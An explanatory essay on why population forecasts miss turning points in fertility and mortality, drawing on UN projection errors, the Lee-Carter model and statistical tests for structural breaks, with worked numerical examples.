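The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at one year's birth rates. In the United States it was about 2.2 in the mid-1930s, 3.7 in 1957 and 1.7 in 1976. Annual births rose from 2.3 million in 1933 to 4.3 million in 1957, then fell to 3.1 million in 1973.

In the 1930s, US experts expected fertility to stay low. A forecaster who agreed and held the rate at 2.2 children per woman would have projected about 40% too few births for 1957, even with the right number of women. A later forecaster who took the baby boom as normal and held the rate at 3.7 would have projected more than twice as many births for 1976 as occurred.

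The United Nations began publishing world projections in 1951, during the baby boom. Keilman (1997), in *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections*, compared those published up to 1991 with outcomes up to 1990. For Northern America, the projected birth rate was too high by an average of 2.5 births per 1,000 people a year, or 600,000 births a year in a population of 240 million. The average error regardless of sign was 3.0, so overestimates made up eleven twelfths of the total error.

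Newer projections were sometimes worse. For Northern America, the average error of the UN's 1966 projections was 1.5 per 1,000 larger than that of its 1958 projections over the years both sets covered. The 1966 set started from 1960, when US birth rates were still close to their peak, and the forecasters probably extrapolated the boom. The error shrank by 2.0 per 1,000 in the next set and by another 3.7 in the one after that, which started from 1970, when the fall in birth rates was well under way.

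### What past errors show about turning points

Forecast errors normally grow with the length of the forecast, so it is hard to tell how much a turning point adds to them. Keilman's figures for the world birth rate help separate the two effects. The table gives projected minus actual births per 1,000 people.

| Published (starting year) | 1965–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 | 1985–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
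| 1958 (1950) | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| 1966 (1960) | −0.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1973 (1965) | 0.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1977 (1970) | | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1982 (1975) | | | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1987 (1980) | | | | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The projections that started from 1960, 1965 and 1970 all had their largest error in 1975–80, although that period was a different distance ahead for each. Their errors then shrank while the horizon kept growing. This pattern suggests that births fell sooner or faster during the 1970s than forecasters expected. Keilman attributes part of the pattern to unforeseen drops in Europe, Northern America and Latin America.

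The 1958 projections of the world birth rate were still too high for 1985–90, by 10.1 births per 1,000 people, or about 50 million births a year in a population of 5 billion. The projections made in the 1980s were slightly too low, perhaps because they extended the steep decline of the previous decade.

Averages over many forecasts can hide missed turns in fertility and mortality. According to the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000), fertility projections for industrial countries were too high by only 1.5% on average after five years and 4.5% after twenty. But in 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the number of children under five was 12% too high. The number of people aged 80 and over was 12% too low, because death rates fell faster than forecasters expected.

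The council also found that accuracy had improved little since 1970, although projections of population growth made in the late 1960s had about two thirds of the error of those made in the late 1950s. Projections were less accurate for small countries. The average error after twenty years was 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with 100 million or more.

Forecasters who try to allow for another turn in fertility must decide how wide a range to give. Keilman and Pham, in a collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein (2004), *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, describe a Dutch forecast whose time-series model gave a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman in 2050. After studying first, second and later births separately, the Dutch forecasters proposed 1.1 to 2.3 instead. The narrower range is easier to use and may well be more realistic. Yet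 Dutch fertility fell from above 3 in the early 1960s to about 1.6 by the late 1970s, so even the wider interval excludes a return to the level of the early 1960s.

### Romania's abortion ban

In October 1966 the Romanian government banned most abortions, which had been the main means of birth control. Births per 1,000 people rose from 14.3 in 1966 to 27.4 in 1967. By 1970 the rate had fallen to 21.1, reversing about half of the increase, as couples found other ways to avoid births. It fell to 18.2 in 1973, rose to about 20 in 1974, and was back at 14.3 by 1983.

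A temporary change that keeps 80% of its effect each year fits the early years well. The initial rise of 13.1 would shrink to 6.7 after three years and 3.4 after six, and the actual figures were 6.8 and 3.9.

Nobody could have estimated in 1968, when the birth rate was still 26.7, how quickly the rise would fade. Two high years in a row looked like a lasting shift, and the ban was still in force. A forecaster who kept the rate at 26.7 would have projected about 175,000 too many births for 1973. Knowing about the decree would have helped predict when births would jump, but earlier birth data included no comparable event from which to judge the size of the jump or how quickly people would adapt.

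Romania's 1966 ban on abortion affected the age structure for much longer than it affected the birth rate. Nearly twice as many children were born in 1967 as in 1966, and this cohort remained much larger than the one before it as it passed through school and into work. Its members were in their early twenties when a new government lifted the ban in December 1989. The birth rate fell from 16.0 per 1,000 people that year to 13.6 in 1990, despite the large number of young adults.

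Statistical evidence also places changes at these two dates. Herteliu, Ileanu and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of religious rules on time of conception in Romania*, tested a daily series of births for 1905–2001 and split it at 1966/67 and 1989/90, among other points. They built the series from the birthdays of people alive at later censuses and divided each day's births by that year's total. This removes changes in the annual total, including the doubling of births, so the test detected a change in how births were spread over the year. It supports the dates but does not measure the size of either break.

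### When death rates stopped falling

Every UN projection that Keilman examined put the world death rate too high. The large exception among the regions was the Soviet Union, where projected death rates were too low by an average of 1.5 per 1,000. In a population of 270 million, that is about 400,000 unexpected deaths a year. The National Research Council notes that life expectancy there had stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years since 1970, while every projection had it rising.

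In sub-Saharan Africa, 20-year projections of life expectancy were almost five years too high. The council suggests that HIV/AIDS, weak economic growth and the slow development of health services may have contributed. In both regions, forecasters had extrapolated a decline in mortality that then slowed, stopped or reversed.

### How the Lee-Carter model forecasts mortality

In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published a model that many demographers and actuaries still use to extrapolate death rates. It reduces the death rates at all ages to one series that changes over time:

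log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + e(x,t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the years in the data. The mortality index k(t) tracks the general level of mortality and falls as people live longer. The coefficient b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to the index, and e(x,t) is the error term.

Doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t) would give the same death rates. To get a single answer, analysts require the b(x) to sum to 1 over all ages and the k(t) to sum to 0 over all years.

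To forecast, an analyst holds a(x) and b(x) fixed and extends only k(t), usually as a random walk with drift. Suppose b(x) is 0.02 at age 70 and k(t) falls by 1.5 a year. The logarithm of the death rate then falls by 0.03 a year, so the rate falls by about 3% a year. A death rate of 2% becomes 1.1% after twenty years. If k(t) fell by 3 a year instead, the rate would drop to 0.6%.

All of the forecast decline in mortality comes from one number, the drift. The drift is an average over the whole record, so if mortality began to fall faster halfway through, the forecast decline is slower than the recent trend at every age.

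### Breaks in the mortality index

Several groups have tested whether the mortality index falls steadily. Li, Chan and Cheung used the Zivot-Andrews test, which looks for one break at an unknown date. They found breaks in the mid-1970s for both the United States and England and Wales, as O'Hare and Li (2014) report in *Identifying Structural Breaks in Stochastic Mortality Models*.

Coelho (2012), in *Modelling and Forecasting Mortality Patterns*, argues that this test can misdate a break. It can also find one where a random walk has merely wandered. In joint work with Luís Catela Nunes, Coelho first applied a test for a change of slope that is valid whether or not the index is a random walk. They studied 18 countries from 1950 (1956 for West Germany) to 2005–2007, with men and women separate:

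| Estimated date of break | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Japan | Japan |
| 1968 | United States | |
| 1975–1979 | Canada, West Germany, Belgium, England and Wales | |
| 1983–1990 | Austria, Italy, France, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | Austria, Italy, Sweden |
| 1994–2000 | Denmark, Portugal, Ireland, Netherlands | Ireland |
| No break found | Finland, Spain | The other 13 countries |

Mortality fell faster after the break in 18 of these 21 cases. The exceptions were Japanese men, Japanese women and Swedish women. An insurer that ignored the break would usually have expected customers to die sooner than they did, and so set aside too little for their pensions.

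The dates for American men (1968) and men in England and Wales (1979) fall before and after the mid-1970s. Li, Chan and Cheung combined the sexes, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence for a faster decline among men is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular year.

### How far the forecasts moved

Coelho and Nunes used Portuguese men, whose life expectancy at birth was 75.9 years in 2007, to show how a structural break affects a forecast. The table compares three versions of the model.

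| Version | Yearly change in the index at the end of the record | Life expectancy in 2030 | Life expectancy in 2050 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | −1.69 | 78.7 | 81.1 (79.5–82.6) |
| Random walk, drift changes in 1996 | −3.09 | 80.9 | 84.8 (84.0–85.6) |
| Fluctuations around a line that bends in 1973 | −2.04 | 78.8 | 81.6 (81.1–82.1) |

Allowing for a break in 1996 adds 3.7 years to the forecast for 2050, while allowing for one in 1973 adds only half a year. The choice of date and model therefore mattered much more than whether to allow for a break at all. The tests favour the 1996 version.

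The intervals are too narrow. The intervals for the two versions with breaks don't overlap, even though both describe the same men, because each is calculated as if its own version were correct. The 1996 version estimates its steeper drift from only 11 yearly changes and then extends it for 43 years. Its interval leaves out the chance that the decline will slow again.

A mortality model may need more than one structural break. *The impact of multiple structural changes on mortality predictions* (van Berkum, Antonio and Vellekoop, 2014) allowed up to five breaks and kept an extra one only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for complexity. For Dutch men aged 60 to 89, the break fell in 1993 when only one was allowed, but in 1972 and 2002 when more were allowed. Allowing more breaks also made the forecasts depend less on whether the data began in 1960, 1970 or 1980.

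They then fitted 14 mortality models to Dutch and Belgian data for 1950–2000 and forecast deaths for 2001–2008. Their results cover 96 combinations of model, country, sex and age range:

| Effect of allowing several breaks on the typical forecast error | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Smaller error | 18 |
| Larger error | 6 |
| No change | 72 |

In most cases the procedure found no break worth including, so the forecast stayed the same. When the forecast did change, it improved three times out of four. Allowing several breaks instead of one changed the result in only two of the 96 combinations. For Dutch women aged 60 to 89, one of the models had a typical error of 471 deaths per age and year with no break, 590 with one and 327 with several. The single break did not capture the most recent change in trend.

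O'Hare and Li, who studied men in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia, are more positive. They found breaks in most cases and report that allowing for them improved forecasts significantly. But their forecasts covered only 2001–2006, which is long enough to show that a model started from the wrong slope but too short to show that the new slope will last.

Using a different model sometimes reduced error far more than adding a break. For Dutch men aged 20 to 89, adding a break to the Lee-Carter model cut its typical error from 241 deaths to 221. A model with cohort effects, which let mortality differ by year of birth, had an error of 85 without a break. Van Berkum and colleagues cite later work by Coelho and Nunes in which evidence of a break could disappear once the model included cohort effects.

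### Smoking as a missing cause

Smoking is an obvious reason mortality might differ by generation. *Does the Impact of the Tobacco Epidemic Explain Structural Changes* (2016), a study of men in 20 developed countries, tested the Lee-Carter index for breaks over 1950–2011 and found 12. After the researchers removed the estimated effect of smoking from the death rates, more than half of the breaks disappeared and the rest became smaller.

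Smoking can produce a break in total mortality even when deaths from other causes decline steadily. Suppose those other deaths start at 1,000 per 100,000 men and fall by 1.5% a year. Smoking causes another 100 deaths per 100,000, which rise by 10 a year for twenty years and then fall by 10 a year. Just before smoking deaths peak, the two trends nearly cancel and total mortality falls by about 1 death per 100,000 a year. Just after the peak, it falls by about 21. A model fitted to total mortality would therefore show a sharp break, although deaths from other causes kept falling at the same rate.

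The finding may also help explain why Coelho and Nunes found so few breaks among women, since women in many countries took up smoking later than men and, as Coelho notes, American women were slower to quit. If so, the mortality trend in some female populations could have turned after those records ended, and a steady index before 2007 would have been poor evidence that it would stay steady.

Forecasting smoking deaths separately is useful because most of them occur decades after people start smoking, so the habits of today's 50-year-olds help predict deaths at 75. A cohort-component projection similarly uses the number of girls already born to project the number of future mothers. But analysts have to estimate how many deaths smoking caused, and any error in that estimate carries over into the adjusted trend.

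Smoking also doesn't explain several of the breaks. The researchers suggest health policy and new medical treatments as further causes. These are harder to use in a forecast, because data on today's population can't show the effects of treatments that haven't been invented.

### COVID-19 at the end of the record

The pandemic raised death rates suddenly, and for a while nobody knew whether they would return to their old path. The extra deaths could be a pulse, or they could leave a level shift if infection did lasting damage to survivors' health or if people had missed treatment for other diseases. Mortality could also be unusually low for a time afterwards if the virus killed frail people who would soon have died anyway.

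A shock distorts a Lee-Carter forecast most when it falls in the final year of data. Suppose the mortality index fell by 2 a year, from 0 in 1969 to −100 in 2019. It should have reached −104 by 2021, but the pandemic left it at −94. The estimated drift weakens from −2 to −1.81 a year, and the forecast for 2050 is −146 instead of −162. If mortality returns to its old path, the forecast has an avoidable error of almost 16, of which 10 comes from the starting point and the rest from the drift.

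The UN left out the pandemic years when estimating its drift. This keeps them from affecting the estimate but assumes that the shock has no lasting effect on the trend. Miranda, Turra and Basellini (2024), in *Forecasting Life Expectancy in São Paulo City, Brazil, amidst the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tried a range of assumptions instead. Between 2019 and 2021, life expectancy in the city fell by more than four years for men and more than three for women. In 2022 it returned to about its 2019 level.

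Their six scenarios treat the recovery as follows:

- The data stop in 2019, as if the pandemic had not happened.
- The data run to 2022 with no adjustment.
- Mortality returns to its 2019 level in 2023.
- Mortality returns in 2023 to the level that the earlier trend predicted for that year.
- Two further scenarios delay each of these returns until 2024.

Life expectancy can return to its old level and still be below its old trend. Men's life expectancy in São Paulo rose from about 40 years in 1920 to 76 in 2019, or by 0.36 years annually. At that pace it would have gained another year by 2022. A city that had returned to its 2019 level by then would have recovered from the fall but may still be a year behind the trend.

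Evidence from outside the mortality series suggests that the rise in mortality was a temporary pulse. Brazil recorded 14.8 million COVID-19 cases in 2021 and 14.1 million in 2022, but deaths fell from about 428,000 to 75,000. Deaths per recorded case dropped from 2.9% to 0.5%, after most of the population had been vaccinated. That makes another year like 2021 less likely, though a small loss may still persist.

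Miranda and colleagues combined the scenarios with many starting years for the data, from 1920 to 1995, and two versions of the Lee-Carter model. This gave 73,200 simulated paths for each sex, with a median life expectancy in 2050 of 81.5 years for men and 88.3 for women. Pooling the paths avoids relying on a single account of the pandemic. The 95% intervals still partly reflect the researchers' judgement, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers included and on giving each the same weight.

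### Models that build in disruptions

Newer models try to separate temporary shocks from the long-term trend automatically. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (Barigou and Robben, 2026) describes two examples. Goes and colleagues (2025) extended the Lee-Carter model with jumps that fade, so that a pandemic raises deaths without changing the long-term trend. A model by Robben and colleagues (2026) switches between ordinary mortality, heatwaves and epidemics, with probabilities that depend on outside conditions.

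Modelling a pandemic as a jump in mortality that fades lets forecasters estimate the rate of recovery instead of choosing between hand-made scenarios, but a record may contain only one large pandemic from which to estimate it. Switching models also assume that past kinds of disruption will recur. Van Berkum and colleagues rejected such models for long-term changes in mortality because they found it hard to predict whether and how past changes would happen again. The assumption is easier to defend for heatwaves, because they recur.

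The model by So and colleagues has two stages. A weekly Lee-Carter model captures the long-term trend and the seasonal pattern. Neural networks then use temperature, humidity, rain and wind to predict how far deaths will depart from that baseline, allowing for delayed effects and effects that spread between neighbouring regions. The researchers used deaths at ages 65 and over in 21 French regions from 1990 to 2019 and kept the last five years for testing.

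Both versions of the model beat the Lee-Carter baseline in every region. Their mean squared error was about 24% lower than that of an earlier neural network that used climate data. Another version produces prediction intervals that widen or narrow with the weather, unlike fixed intervals based on average past errors.

These gains apply to shocks that last weeks. The test ended before COVID-19, and a forecast for 2050 would also require predicting the weather. If heatwaves became steadily more frequent, or a new treatment sped up the underlying decline in mortality, the long-term forecast would still depend on how the baseline model extended its trend.

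## Finding breaks in a completed series

Researchers found the breaks in mortality by testing complete records, often decades after the event. In these tests, an analyst fits the same data with and without a break, then calculates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference in fit.

### A break at a known date

Suppose a country's annual net migration over ten years, in thousands, was 120, 80, 110, 90, 100, 60, 20, 50, 30 and 40, and the government tightened its visa rules at the end of year 5. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares how well the data fit a single mean for all ten years with how well they fit separate means for the first five years and the last five.

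The mean of all ten years is 70. The squared distances from 70 add up to 11,000. With separate means of 100 for the first five years and 40 for the last five, they add up to only 2,000. The test statistic is the improvement in fit divided by the variance that remains:

F = [(11,000 − 2,000) / 1] / [2,000 / 8] = 9,000 / 250 = 36

The 1 is the number of coefficients added, here a second mean, and the 8 is the ten observations minus the two means. If the mean had never changed and the errors were independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F would exceed 5.32 in 5% of series and 36 in about one in 3,000.

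These probabilities hold only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the migration figures. The date of a new law meets this condition. An analyst who notices the drop on a graph and then tests that year has already searched for the most favourable date.

### An unknown date

When nobody knows the date, the analyst can run the Chow test at every plausible date and keep the largest F. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the record, where one of the two means would rest on very few observations. For the ten-year series this leaves seven dates:

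| Last year before the break | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.1 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 36.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The test statistic exceeds 5.32 at four dates, although the series has only one break, because a split one year too early or too late still separates mostly high years from mostly low ones.

The search also finds false breaks in stable series. Each date tested is another chance for random errors to look like a shift, and the analyst keeps the most extreme result. In a long series, the 5% critical value of F for one extra mean is 3.84 if the date was chosen in advance. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives simulated critical values for the largest F. With 15% trimming, they are 8.68 at the 5% level and 7.12 at the 10% level, so an analyst who used 3.84 would report breaks in far more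 than 10% of stable series.

These values apply to long series, and ten observations are too few to rely on them, but reordering the data gives an exact check. If the order of the ten figures were random, the five highest would be equally likely to fall in any of 252 sets of five years. Only two of these sets, the first five years and the last five, give an F of 36 or more at any date. The probability is 2/252, or 0.8%, which is still strong evidence of a break.

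Even with a much longer record, the long-series distribution can overstate the evidence for a break. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US GDP on about 200 quarterly observations from 1960 to 2011. Under the long-series distribution, the largest statistic had a 0.8% probability of being at least as high as the observed value if there were no break. Hansen then simulated many series without a break, using errors of the same size as the real ones, and computed the largest statistic for each. The probability rose to 10.6%, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

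The best-fitting date is itself an estimate. For a single shift in a mean, with independent errors of constant variance, a formula that Hansen takes from the econometrician Jushan Bai gives a 95% margin of

11.0 · σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the errors and δ is the size of the shift. In the ten-year series σ² is 250 and δ is 60, so the margin is 0.8 years. If the mean had fallen by only 20, the margin would be 6.9 years and the interval would cover the whole record. As Casini and Perron explain, only the observations near a break help to date it, so a longer record doesn't identify the exact year.

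Bai's intervals also tend to be too narrow when the break is small. For the GDP model, his 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's method, which is more reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, when the data end.

### Is it a random walk or a broken trend?

A series has a unit root if random errors change its level permanently, as in a random walk. A series that returns to a trend after each error can look very similar if the trend bends once, so an analyst who overlooks the bend can wrongly conclude that the series has a unit root. Similarly, an unrecognised shift in the mean pushes the estimated φ of an AR(1) model towards 1.

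The ten-year migration series shows the effect on a small scale. Regressing each year's figure on the previous one gives a φ of 0.57, so above-average years appear to follow one another. Within each five-year regime, the same regression gives −0.7, so high years tend to be followed by low ones. The apparent persistence comes entirely from the shift in the mean. Castle and colleagues cite 1991 work by Hendry and Neale in which unmodelled shifts badly distorted unit-root tests in this way.

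Perron had allowed for a bend by fixing its date in advance, at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, objected that this treats a date chosen from experience as if it were independent of the data. In their test, the analyst fits a regression like this one for each possible break date:

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + b·t + d·S(t) + g·D(t) + α·y(t−1) + past changes in y + e(t)

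S(t) is a step that switches from 0 to 1 at the break, and D(t) counts the years since then. The series is a random walk if α is zero and returns to its trend if α is negative. The analyst keeps the date at which the evidence for a negative α is strongest, then compares the result with a stricter critical value that allows for the search. Zivot and Andrews found less evidence against a random walk than Perron had for many of the same series, but more for a few.

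The test is mainly for a unit root, although it is often used to date breaks. Its null hypothesis is a random walk without a break, and it selects the break date least favourable to that hypothesis. This helps explain Coelho's objections to using it on mortality.

Wiratama, Kim and Ko (2019), in *On the Structural Change of the Lee-Carter Model and Its Actuarial Application*, instead used the test that Coelho and Nunes had used, which is valid with or without a unit root. They applied it to 44 to 47 annual values of the mortality index in six countries. For British men, the largest t-statistic for a change of slope was 8.61 if the index fluctuated around a trend, but 1.63 if it was a random walk. The combined statistic was 1.70, below the critical value of 2.56, so they found no break, although the same data would have looked like they contained an obvious one if they had assumed a stable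 trend.

### Several breaks: the Bai-Perron method

Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks at unknown dates. An analyst who uses their method takes these steps:

1. Decide which coefficients can change, the largest number of breaks to consider and the shortest regime to allow, often 15% of the record.
2. Calculate the squared error of every possible segment. A 60-year series has at most 1,830 segments.
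3. For each number of breaks, find the dates that minimise the total squared error.
4. Decide how many breaks to keep.
5. Estimate the coefficients in each regime and the uncertainty of each date.

Dynamic programming lets the analyst complete the third step without checking all of the about 5 million ways to place five breaks in 60 years. If the last regime starts in year 41, for example, the earlier breaks must divide years 1 to 40 in the best possible way. The analyst finds the best division of each shorter period once and reuses it.

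For the fourth step, the analyst can test no break against one, then one against two, and so on, each time looking for another break inside the existing regimes. For mortality, van Berkum and colleagues instead used a complexity penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They also required each regime to last at least five years, warning that a shorter minimum can pick up spurious effects and a longer one can exclude real breaks.

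If each regime must last at least two years, adding a second break to the ten-year migration series reduces the squared error only from 2,000 to 1,917. The first break reduced it by 9,000, so any reasonable rule would select only one break.

According to Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, the usual Bai-Perron computation can't handle a trend that changes slope without a jump in level, because it also lets the level change at each break. Doornik's alternative can fit such a trend. It removes one break at a time and looks for a better place for it, until no move improves the fit, though this doesn't guarantee the best possible set of dates.

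Looking for too few slope changes can also give wrong dates. If a series has two level shifts and the analyst looks for only one, the estimate falls near one of the real dates once there is enough data. If the series has two slope changes instead, the estimate can fall on a date when neither change happened. Analysts can avoid this by dating breaks in the yearly changes rather than in the counts, because a slope change in a population is a level shift in its growth.

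### A penalty for every break: PELT

An analyst can also choose the number and dates of the breaks together, by minimising

total squared error + β · (number of breaks)

The penalty β is the minimum improvement in fit that justifies an extra break. A common choice for a shift in the mean is 2·σ²·ln(n), where n is the number of observations. With σ² at 250 and ten years of data, β is about 1,150. The first break in the migration series improves the fit by 9,000, far more than β, so it is justified.

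PELT ("pruned exact linear time") is an algorithm that finds this minimum quickly. It works through the series year by year, storing the lowest penalised cost so far and the possible dates of the last break. By year 7 of the migration series, a single regime has a cost of 6,943, compared with 2,950, including the penalty, for a break after year 5. Even if the single regime ended in year 7 and a new one began, its total would still be almost 4,000 higher. PELT therefore drops "no break before year 7" from all later calculations, and this pruning never discards the best solution.

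If breaks keep occurring as the series grows, the computing time rises roughly in proportion to the length of the series. This speed matters for millions of observations but hardly at all for 60 annual counts. Casini and Perron leave such fast methods out of their survey because economists seldom need them.

The choice of β matters far more to a demographer than the choice of algorithm. If the analyst underestimated the noise and set β at 400, the method would put the first year of the migration series in its own regime, because separating that year's value of 120 lowers the squared error by 500. Positive autocorrelation also produces false breaks, because a run of high years looks like a shift in the mean.

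### A possible step at every date

In step-indicator saturation, the analyst adds a step variable for every possible date and keeps the significant ones. This creates about as many variables as observations, so an ordinary regression can't estimate them all at once. Software therefore adds them in blocks.

A simplified version for the ten-year series uses two blocks and a 5% significance level:

- The first block has steps after years 1 to 5. Only the step after year 5 is significant, with a t-statistic of 3.5.
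- The second block has steps after years 6 to 9. Only the step after year 6 is significant, with a t-statistic of 3.1.
- In a regression with both steps, the one after year 6 has a t-statistic of 1.5, so the analyst drops it. The step after year 5 then has a t-statistic of 6, the square root of the Chow test's 36.

The second block gave the wrong year because it had no step at the right one. Real software repeats the search over many combinations of blocks.

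Castle and colleagues note that the method does not require a preset maximum number of breaks or minimum regime length, so it can find shifts at the start or end of a record. In simple models without breaks, the average share of possible steps that it retains by mistake is about equal to the chosen significance level. A 60-year series has 59 possible steps, so on average about 0.6 false steps remain at a 1% level and 0.06 at a 0.1% level.

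The stricter level makes real breaks harder to find. In the earlier example, a region's mean net migration falls from 20,000 to 12,000, and the standard deviation is 5,000. With 57 years before the fall and three after it, a test of the correct step would be significant about half the time at the 1% level and about one time in five at the 0.1% level.

The methods rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Number of breaks | Spacing | Noise |
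|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | One, at a date chosen in advance | Enough years on each side to estimate the coefficients | Independent errors with constant variance |
| Largest F | One, at an unknown date | Usually outside the first and last 15% | As for Chow; adjusted versions allow moderate autocorrelation |
| Zivot-Andrews | None if the series is a random walk, otherwise one | Away from the ends | Autocorrelated, if the regression includes enough past changes |
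| Bai-Perron | Unknown, up to a chosen maximum | A minimum regime length, often 5–15% of the record | Adjusted versions allow moderate autocorrelation but not a unit root |
| PELT | Unknown, governed by the penalty | No minimum unless the analyst sets one | Usually independent errors with a known variance |
| Step-indicator saturation | Unknown, with no maximum | No minimum | Roughly normal errors, independent once the model includes past values |

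### Short and autocorrelated series

Demographic series rarely have independent errors, and many have only about 60 annual values. Doornik simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations with no break and tested each for a change of slope. A sound test at the 5% level should report a break in 5% of them.

| Persistence of errors (φ) | Basic test | Adjusted for autocorrelation | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|---|
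| 0 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 23% | 3% |
| 1 (unit root) | 98% | 47% | 11% |

With strongly persistent errors, the basic test detects a break in almost every stable series. Doornik's version uses the larger of two statistics, one computed from the series and one from its yearly changes. It works much better in these simulations, but when the errors have a unit root, it still detects about twice as many false breaks as it should.

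Another set of simulations measured how often Doornik's test detected real breaks. At each break the slope changed by half the standard deviation of one year's random shock.

| Persistence (φ) | One real break, detected in 60 years | Same, in 120 years | Second of two real breaks, detected in 60 years | Same, in 120 years | False second break in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 6% |
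| 0.5 | 91% | 100% | 39% | 97% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 75% | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 | 43% | 68% | 11% | 17% | 11% |

With 60 years of data and a φ of 0.9, the test found a single break less than half the time. It reported a second break in 11% of series with a second break and 9% of series without one, so such a result is almost no evidence that a second break occurred. Failing to find a break is equally weak evidence that the process was stable.

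Cutting the minimum regime length from 15% to 5% of the record didn't improve detection of the second break in 120-year series with a unit root and two real breaks. Detection stayed at 17%, while reports of a third, nonexistent break rose from 5% to 14%.

A larger break can be harder to find. Casini and Perron describe simulations by Vogelsang in which one version of the largest-statistic test lost power as the shift grew, until it detected nothing. That version estimates the noise from the model without a break, so a large shift inflates the estimate. In the ten-year migration series, the variance around a single mean is about 1,220, nearly five times the variance of 250 within the two regimes.

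Testing several series together is one way to get more information from short records, and Casini and Perron report that it improves precision substantially. If a border closure affected ten regions in the same year, a joint test could find a break too small to detect in any one of them. The gain depends on the regions having the same break date.

### Interpolated data

Many countries lack annual records of births or migration, so agencies interpolate between censuses or surveys, which can create a break where none occurred.

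Suppose a population's annual growth falls by 1,000 each year, from 24,500 in the first year to 5,500 in the twentieth. The population grows by 200,000 in the first decade and 100,000 in the second. An agency with censuses only at the start, after ten years and after twenty would interpolate growth of 20,000 a year and then 10,000 a year. A model with one break would fit the interpolated series perfectly and place the break at the middle census, although growth had been slowing at a constant rate.

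Doornik applied the trend tests to World Bank fertility rates for 192 countries from 1960 to 2020. At the 1% level, the basic test found at least two breaks in all but ten countries. The adjusted test found at least two in 46 countries, and Doornik's own test did so in 27. Even the results for those 27 probably include artefacts. Doornik notes that the data for high-fertility countries are usually interpolated and too smooth, and that straight segments often only approximate a curve.

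Tests for breaks can also miss real events. Doornik found a break in four of the eight largest EU countries (Germany, Italy, France and the Netherlands) but not in Romania, where an abortion ban made the rate jump before it fell back. The model missed this because it allowed only for changes of slope lasting at least six years. A finding of "no break" therefore applies only to the kind of break the analyst tested for.

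### Breaks near the ends of the record

Forecasters care most about breaks in the last few years, where most of these methods are weakest. If annual net migration to the United States has shifted to a lower mean since 2025, an analyst with data from 1990 and 15% trimming couldn't consider 2025 as a break date until about 2030. Doornik makes the same point about the effect of COVID-19 on fertility, since the shortest regime allowed in a 60-year record is typically six or nine years.

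Fertility in the 1960s shows what a short regime at the edge of the data does to a test. In several European countries, fertility rose for a few years after 1960 and then fell rapidly. The rise was too short to count as a separate regime, and it also obscured the later break. Doornik repeated the test with later starting years:

| First year of data | Germany: probability of a result this strong without a break | United Kingdom |
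|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 1961 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 1962 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 1963 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 1965 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Starting the series three years later changed the evidence from weak to strong in both countries. Fertility clearly levels off after the 1970s on a graph, so the later starting years probably give the better answer. But an analyst who keeps moving the start until the result becomes significant is searching again, so the stated probabilities no longer hold.

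Hansen describes a test by Andrews for breaks near the end of a record. The analyst compares the model's errors in the last few years with its errors in every earlier run of the same length. In a 60-year record, for example, the 57 years before the last three contain 55 overlapping three-year runs. If only one of those runs has errors as extreme as the last three years, the p-value is 1/55, or about 2%. The test can show that recent years are unusual, but not whether the change will last.

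### A Bai-Perron study of Türkiye

*Application of a breakpoint model to population growth in Türkiye* (Miladinov, 2021) applies the Bai-Perron method to 57 annual observations from 1965 to 2021. The model relates the logarithm of the population growth rate to the death rate, the total fertility rate and net migration. Miladinov found four breaks, in 1976, 1984, 2004 and 2013, and took them as evidence that growth followed a different trend in each period.

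The evidence for those dates is weak. The five regimes last 11, 8, 20, 9 and 9 years, and each has its own four coefficients, so the model estimates 20 coefficients from 57 observations. With 15% trimming, no regime could be shorter than eight years. Three of the five last eight or nine years, so the trimming may have influenced the dates.

Some coefficients are also hard to interpret. A higher death rate lowers population growth in the balancing equation if births and migration stay the same, but in Miladinov's results it goes with significantly higher growth in 1976–1983 and 2004–2012. This is probably because the model leaves out the number of potential mothers. The coefficients can shift as the age structure changes, even if people's behaviour stays the same. Miladinov acknowledges that different demographic variables would probably lead to a different conclusion.

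Another problem is that the annual values were largely interpolated. Miladinov downloaded them in March 2022 from Macrotrends, a website that republishes UN estimates. At that time, the UN still estimated vital rates for five-year periods.

The paper's discussion lists different breaks, in 1994, 2001, 2010 and 2014, but attributes them to the same analysis. The stated procedure can't have produced those dates, because two of the regimes would last only seven and four years.

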